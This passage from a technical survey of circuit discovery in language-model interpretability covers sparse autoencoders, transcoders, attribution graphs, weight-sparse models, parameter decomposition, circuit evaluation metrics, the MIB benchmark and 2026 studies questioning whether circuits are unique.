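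The policy also depends on EAP-IG to choose its candidate edges, so it cannot recover any that EAP-IG leaves out. Khadka had to exclude induction for this reason. Although the induction circuit is well studied, the behaviour is spread so widely in GPT-2 Small that a faithful circuit was possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges, which is half of the whole graph and far more than the policy could handle.

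## Circuits built from learned features and from weights

A search algorithm can identify the right heads, MLP layers and edges without explaining the behaviour. If it correctly identifies an edge from the first MLP layer to a head in the tenth layer, the researcher knows that the behaviour depends on something passing along that edge, but not what it is. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and contributes to most of what the model does, so knowing that a behaviour depends on it rules out very few explanations. Wang and colleagues could describe the heads in the IOI circuit because attention patterns are visible and the sentences they used were all alike, but they had no comparable way to describe the MLP layers.

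Coarse units also limit how people can use a circuit. Deleting an attention head to remove one unwanted influence from a model also disrupts anything else the head does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to build circuits from features instead in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Researchers first have to find those features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It takes the activations $x$ at one place in the model, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the original from that list:

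$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the reconstructed activations differ more from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a higher value leaves fewer features active on each token but makes the reconstruction worse.

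The two-neuron example from the first section, in which one concept sets neuron A to 2 and neuron B to 1, shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder could reproduce that concept perfectly with one feature per neuron, at strengths 2 and 1, for a penalty of $3\lambda$. It could also use a single feature with direction $(2, 1)$. If every direction has length 1, that feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, so the penalty is $2.24\lambda$. Training therefore favours one feature per concept. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

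Many of the learned features correspond to human concepts, which is an empirical finding, since nothing in the loss refers to such concepts. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts on which it is most active.

Marks and colleagues built circuits with learned features as the nodes and estimated each feature's effect from gradients, as in attribution patching. They used these circuits in a method called SHIFT, in which a person reviews the features that a classifier relies on and picks out those irrelevant to its task. Disabling these features makes the classifier generalise better. They also found thousands of circuits without supervision, for behaviours that a program had picked out.

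The units in these circuits are easier to interpret than attention heads, but there are very many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that the method needs circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain behaviour.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one place in the network. It doesn't describe how a feature before an MLP layer produces a feature after it, because that effect still runs through the layer's polysemantic neurons. A transcoder addresses this with a small change to the training target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, with the same kind of sparsity penalty:

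$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction. A trained transcoder can replace the MLP layer, and a researcher can then study the transcoder's features instead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted sparse modules into GPT-2 Small in this way. These modules make the effects through the MLP layers and through what the heads copy strictly linear, so the method can calculate each effect without the straight-line approximation that makes EAP unreliable.

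Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the idea into a full procedure at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer, and each feature can write to the output of its own MLP layer and of all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

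JumpReLU sets an activation $a$ to 0 unless it passes a threshold. The sparsity penalty for each feature is $\lambda \tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a)$, where $c$ is another setting. Since tanh levels off at 1, every clearly active feature adds about the same amount, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec}}\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

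A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Errors at one layer carry into the next. On test prompts that the original 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, its replacement predicted the same next token 50% of the time.

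The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the error in each reconstruction, and add that error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used to rescale activations at their values from that run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may use a different mechanism.

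### Building and reading an attribution graph

Freezing makes the remaining arithmetic simple. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a total weight $w_{s \to t}$ on a later feature $t$, the edge between them has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the input to $t$ is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Besides features, its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the added corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. An error node has no incoming edges, so any influence that starts there is unexplained.

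Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm adds up the strength of all paths from each node to the output and removes the nodes that matter least. The default setting removes about 90% of nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. It left 55 nodes on one acronym prompt.

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the invented acronym with the single token "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. The token "Digital" activates three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts, and these lead to features that promote an answer beginning with D. In the same way, "Analytics" leads to features for an A in second place, and "Group" leads to features for a G in third. Later features for "DA" followed by something receive input from both of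 the first two paths. All the paths meet at features that promote "DAG" itself, which raise its logit. Features that respond to being inside an acronym also contribute.

People wrote these descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also grouped the features by hand. The three "Digital" features differ in ways that don't matter here, so the team treated them as one unit, but the same grouping would be wrong for a prompt about capitalisation. They tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce the range of groupings they needed for their explanations.

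They then tested the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of every activation in a group and measuring the downstream effects. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as the graph predicted.

The results for an addition prompt, 36 + 59, were less clear. Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiments support the separation of the pathways more strongly than any exact account of the arithmetic.

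### Where attribution graphs fall short

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, although the model must account for the N already being there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The graph can't show this because it traces the information heads move between tokens but treats their attention patterns as given. The interventions also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal the effect either. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs by explaining attention patterns in terms of interacting features. Gao and colleagues call this progress but say that it doesn't usually lead to simple attention circuits, because the interactions are spread over many heads.

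Error nodes are another gap. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, only 37% did. The cross-layer design improves on this partly by shortening chains of features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer version contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the original model does pass the signal along step by step.

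Ameisen and colleagues measured this risk by applying the same perturbations to the original model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the two responses were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies compounded through the following layers. Influence in the graph still predicted which features would respond to disabling an earlier one, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which is how the team mostly used them, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

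Software now does the mechanical part of this work. For a model with trained transcoders, *circuit-tracer* computes the graph, displays it for annotation and runs interventions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the method's release for openly available models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications by researchers from five organisations. A person still chooses the prompt, interprets the features, groups them and decides which paths matter. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, but the published diagrams are much smaller. Their creators left out parts that are necessary for the answer but that they found uninteresting, such as features for "this is a maths problem", and deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

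### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoid the replacement model by training a language model whose own circuits are small. They keep most of its weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the number of entries kept from all of them to the target. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

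Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that performed well. The method resembles subnetwork probing, but its nodes are individual neurons and channels (single numbers that a layer reads or writes). Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted text equally well. Removing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely reduced it.

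The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The circuit also explains where a later attention head attends. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

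Researchers used a second circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict a failure that nobody had already observed. Few published circuits have led to such a prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the circuit and the full model made this error, as did similarly capable dense models.

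These results came from circuits that the researchers picked because they seemed simple. They interpreted three, and each took one researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking descriptions by patching. The search for a circuit is automated, but a person still has to work out what its nodes do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a pipeline for explaining single weights to one of these models and reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

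A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They conclude that the method can't produce an interpretable frontier model or fully explain an existing one.

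Gao and colleagues therefore tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one. At each layer they trained a "bridge", a pair of maps that translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow topics that matter for safety, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a large model does.

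### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the network as it is and divide up its weights. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent responds to incoming activity along one direction, $V_c$, and writes its result along another, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so each concept in superposition can have its own subcomponent. Unlike a transcoder, the sum of the subcomponents stays within the original architecture. Any part of the matrix that the sum leaves out goes into an extra term that training keeps small.

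Many such sums give the same matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues want one in which each input needs few of the parts. They train a second network to give every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. They then run the model with each subcomponent multiplied by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. Training penalises high importances and any change in the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. Some of the values $r_c$ are random, and an adversarial optimiser chooses others by searching for the most damaging combination.

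The adversary matters when subcomponents cancel each other out. If one adds 0.5 to a logit and another subtracts 0.5, deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only tests the final circuit could discard the pair. The adversary can delete one and keep the other, which shifts the logit by 0.5, so both have to count as important. This addresses the weakness that made ACDC prone to discarding the Negative Name Movers.

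Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were used, with an average of 205 per token. Doubling or quadrupling the number available left the number used almost unchanged. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. Subcomponents and transcoder features scored similarly on an automated test of how coherent each unit's inputs are.

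The method also handles attention without freezing it. One head in the model attends mostly to the previous token, and this behaviour comes from one pair of subcomponents that runs through several heads. Removing the interaction between the two subcomponents eliminates attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it was strong. Labelling that one head a previous-token head, as in a circuit of whole heads, would describe the head accurately but misplace the mechanism.

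The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents on and 2.94 with only those of nonzero importance on. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. With standard training, the method lost less performance than transcoders at the same sparsity. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objectives, although their method did better when tested on an objective it was not trained for.

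To test whether the parts do what they appear to do, Bushnaq and colleagues took one subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere, though they say they chose a favourable case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

Bushnaq and colleagues' circuits become harder to read as they become more complete. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Pruning the graph without the adversary left six subcomponents in two easily described paths. One carries the fact that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. Alone, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when the adversary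 can vary the parts judged unimportant, the probability falls below 0.0005. Pruning with the adversary leaves 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main paths by hand and did not try to explain all 150 parts. They hope to automate the tracing, since a full account of even this small model would need many more prompts and paths. They suspect that much published work on circuits has the same defect as their six-part graph, because most methods for finding a small subnetwork never test it against an adversary.

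## Whether a discovered circuit is the right one

Bushnaq and colleagues' two graphs for "The princess lost her crown" describe the same model on the same prompt, yet one has six parts and the other has 150. Researchers have to choose between circuits with every search algorithm, because each setting of the threshold, penalty or edge budget gives a different one. They judge the candidates mostly by faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

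### Three measures of a circuit

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else corrupted, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every component is corrupted. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. If the corrupted prompts call for the opposite answer, the empty circuit might score −4. A circuit that scores 2 then has a faithfulness of $(2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$.

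Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit is a simpler ratio that leaves out the empty circuit. By that ratio, the circuit in this example would score 2/4, or 50%. Both versions can exceed 100%, because a circuit can outperform the full model, for example when it excludes the Negative Name Movers.

A faithful circuit may still lack components that the full model would rely on if others were disabled. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by disabling a set $K$ of the circuit's components in both the circuit $C$ and the full model $N$ and comparing the two scores. A circuit is complete if $|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$ is small for every choice of $K$. In the three-edge network used earlier to compare search algorithms, where $m = 2a + \min(1, b + c)$, the circuit $\{a, c\}$ has a faithfulness of 1. Disabling $c$ lowers the circuit's score to 2, but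 the full network still scores 3 because $b$ takes over, so the circuit is incomplete.

A related test removes the whole circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes circuits as necessary and sufficient for a task, and generally no larger than 5% of the model. The circuit $\{a, c\}$ is sufficient but not necessary, because the network still scores 1 without it.

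A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, and researchers measure this in two ways that can give different results. Mueller and colleagues use the circuit's size, so $\{a, c\}$ scores better than $\{a, b, c\}$ even though it is missing part of the complete circuit. Wang and colleagues test whether each component matters once some set of the others is disabled. Edge $b$ passes this test, because removing it when $c$ is already disabled lowers the score from 3 to 2, and the complete circuit counts as minimal. Size is much easier to compute, because the second test can require a search over sets of components, and even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets.

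### One circuit, several scores

The faithfulness of 0.75 in the example above depends on measuring logit difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one, and other studies use accuracy. If the model behaves the same way on every prompt and considers only two answers, the same circuit gets these scores:

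| Metric | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability difference | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so halving a large logit difference barely changes them. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher logit. Averaging can also hide differences between the circuit and the full model. For example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half has an average of 1, even though it doesn't match the full model's logit difference on any prompt.

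The choice of replacement values can matter even more. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for subject–verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are") from five Pythia models. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, the circuits kept 89.5–93.8% of the model's accuracy on average. When they used zeros instead, the circuits were right 33–51% of the time, no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues favour values from a matched prompt because the component could take those values in normal use. Zeros may put the rest of the network in a state it does not normally enter, so a low score could reflect that disruption rather than a missing part of the circuit.

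Researchers also differ in which edges they leave active when they test a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most studies use source-level evaluation or something similar. On a copying task, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the same set of edges by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so much of the source-level performance came from edges that the algorithm had discarded.

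### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many choices, a new method could look better than an old one because its creators tested it differently. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to set these choices in advance. Two of its four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, were already popular with circuit researchers. The other two are multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer given in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions divided into Easy and Challenge. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each task comes with fixed corrupted prompts and a private test set.

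MIB doesn't score a single circuit. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark computes two areas from their faithfulness:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of edges kept. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards methods that find components which help the model do the task, and higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) rewards methods that match the full model, including its mistakes, and 0 is best. CMD is therefore the relevant score for anyone who wants to explain what the model does.

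Both scores give very little weight to circuits with less than 5% of the edges, because these cover only 5% of the horizontal axis. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from then on. The benchmark's approximation gives this method a CMD of about 0.014, close to the best possible, even though every circuit small enough for a person to read is useless.

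For IOI, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a circuit they had specified, so they could check the selected edges against that circuit. They scored this test by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC. A perfect score is 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD: ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | AUROC: known circuit |
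|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Trained edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version Hanna and colleagues proposed, did best on average across both area scores. Plain EAP and trained masks were competitive. Methods that select whole components did badly because selecting a component includes all its outgoing edges.

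Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen and on the known circuit, although EAP and EAP-IG are supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because it was run on fewer examples, since it is so slow, and because it tests each edge separately.

Results on the known circuit also show that a method can score worse on faithfulness but better on correctness. When EAP used average activations as replacement values, its CMD on GPT-2 Small was 0.29, far worse than the 0.03 it got with values from corrupted prompts. Yet it recovered the known circuit slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73. Mueller and colleagues expected the corrupted prompts to do well on CMD because the evaluation uses the same replacement. One specially trained model isn't enough to establish how general the discrepancy is, but a method does have an advantage when its search and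 its test rely on the same assumptions.

A second track of MIB tests whether researchers have correctly identified what a part of the model represents. For example, a researcher might claim that certain directions in a model's activity store whether an addition needs a carried 1. If so, moving that signal from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into a run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method used the hypothesised variable to guide which directions it learned. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, so features that are easier to read are not always better places to intervene. When researchers swapped the variable that holds the answer to an ARC Easy question in Gemma-2 2B, they got the predicted output 70% of the time with autoencoder features, 82% with neurons and 88% with the guided method, averaged over layers.

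### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The two most successful ideas were combining several methods and removing edges whose effects were unstable.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged each edge's scores from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and a trained mask. They trained the mask starting from the EAP-IG scores so that it would converge faster. On the three combinations of model and task they entered, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 with EAP-IG alone to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03.

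At a CPR of 1.59, the circuits already outperformed the full model by a wide margin, so the increase to 1.83 moved them further from its behaviour. Arad and colleagues report an extreme CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. If average faithfulness is 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20, yet the same method has a CMD of 0.04 on that task, so the two scores must come from different selections of edges. A method that does well on both scores has found one set of circuits that boosts task performance and another that matches the model's behaviour.

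For their entry, Nikankin and colleagues observed that an edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose score changed sign. They also set the proportion of helpful edges directly and built the circuit with an optimisation algorithm instead of the usual greedy method. In Arad and colleagues' table, this combination has a higher CPR than EAP-IG in seven of nine cases, by up to 0.31. CMD barely changed in most cases, but on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

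Even these modest gains may be overstated. The entries were scored on the private test set, but the baseline figures in the table match those Mondorf and colleagues report for the public set. They also report private-set scores for EAP-IG in three cases. Compared with those scores, CPR with filtering and the accompanying changes was the same in one case and slightly lower in the other two.

### Three studies from 2026

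MIB assumes that each task has a circuit to find. Three studies from May and June 2026 tested that assumption in different ways.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit recurs across examples and differs from the circuits of other tasks. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2–4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they extracted a circuit from the top 10% of components, ranked by EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

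Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but disabling it reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific but less consistent. The gap in accuracy loss rose to 29.4 points, but the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of each example's circuit. RelP gave the same pattern, and sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons.

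The search algorithm affected the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the overlap between tasks may be a real property of the model, which could use the same general components for many tasks.

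In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples from pairs of tasks and ran an ordinary circuit search on each mixture. One pair was addition and entity binding, in which the model must recall, for example, which object is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms, but 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

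They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task with different syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

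Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the examples before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge separately for each example, clusters examples with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. It perfectly separated examples from different tasks. It also put the two variants into different clusters in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. In four of those seven pairs, the clusters' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, compared with two when examples were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping, so at present the method detects only the clearest differences.

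Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for what appears to be one mechanism. Their main task gives the model a string of unrelated words, repeats the first five, and asks for the word that followed them the first time. They ran ACDC on versions with rarer and more common words. The circuits differed, and overlap was slightly higher within a word-frequency band than between bands. In the largest model, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

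If the edges found for only one band do something specific to that band, they should raise accuracy more on it than on the other bands. To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all bands and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Three searches on the same band also produced different circuits that worked equally well on one another's data, with only 21–27% of edges appearing in all three.

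A test that never detects different mechanisms would also produce this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

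### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies undermine the idea that a faithful circuit is *the* circuit for a task. Rai and colleagues often found different mechanisms within one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found one mechanism behind many circuits. These findings may differ because the two studies varied different things. Changing how common the words are does not change the required computation, but adding a third person to an IOI sentence may. The two studies' results also agree where their tasks are most alike. In Rai and colleagues' task of continuing repeated sequences, circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

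The one-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other or that the two may partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw one-way differences but attribute them to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, which rules out that exact explanation, but a harder variant might still need more edges than the fixed budget allowed. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than the 86 that failed in only one.

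Findings on whether circuits are specific to one task can also be reconciled. Li and Subramani found that disabling one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as its own, while Rai and colleagues found that one task's circuit could not perform another. Two tasks may depend on the same MLP layers, so that removing those layers breaks both, while each also needs connections that the other's circuit lacks.

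How well EAP-IG performs also depends on the test. It did best in MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But in Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. Mueller and colleagues didn't test ACDC, and they measured logit difference across a wide range of circuit sizes, so failing at small sizes lowers a method's score only a little.

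### When several explanations fit the evidence

A circuit is non-identifiable when the evidence can't distinguish it from other circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines this precisely using a tolerance for faithfulness. If two different circuits both fall within the tolerance, neither is unique, and the problem is worse when they share few edges.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a proof for a very small network. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out $\{A, B\}$, the one that describes the whole network, and does not decide between the other two.

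Interventions on single nodes can distinguish between the candidate explanations. Setting $B$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1, but an explanation that includes only $A$ predicts 0. Setting $A$ to 1 instead rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ remains.

An algorithm that patches in only one direction misses one kind of structure. In the three-edge network, corrupting $b$ in a clean run has no effect because $c$ alone keeps the score at 1, but putting the clean value of $b$ into a corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 1. If the network needed both edges, with $\min(b, c)$ in place of $\min(1, b + c)$, corrupting $b$ in a clean run would lower the score to 0, while putting its clean value into a corrupted run would have no effect.

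Explanations of what a circuit's parts do can also be ambiguous. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual standards. They found multiple perfect circuits for the same network, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size.

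Running a search several times solves only part of this problem. If circuits vary because the algorithm is noisy, researchers can keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study. But if several circuits are equally good, more runs will only produce more of them. The model may also contain redundant pathways that each perform the whole task. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results don't establish this, and that distinguishing such redundancy from ambiguity in the choice of subgraph would require disabling several circuits in a targeted way.

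### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three tests that a circuit should pass.

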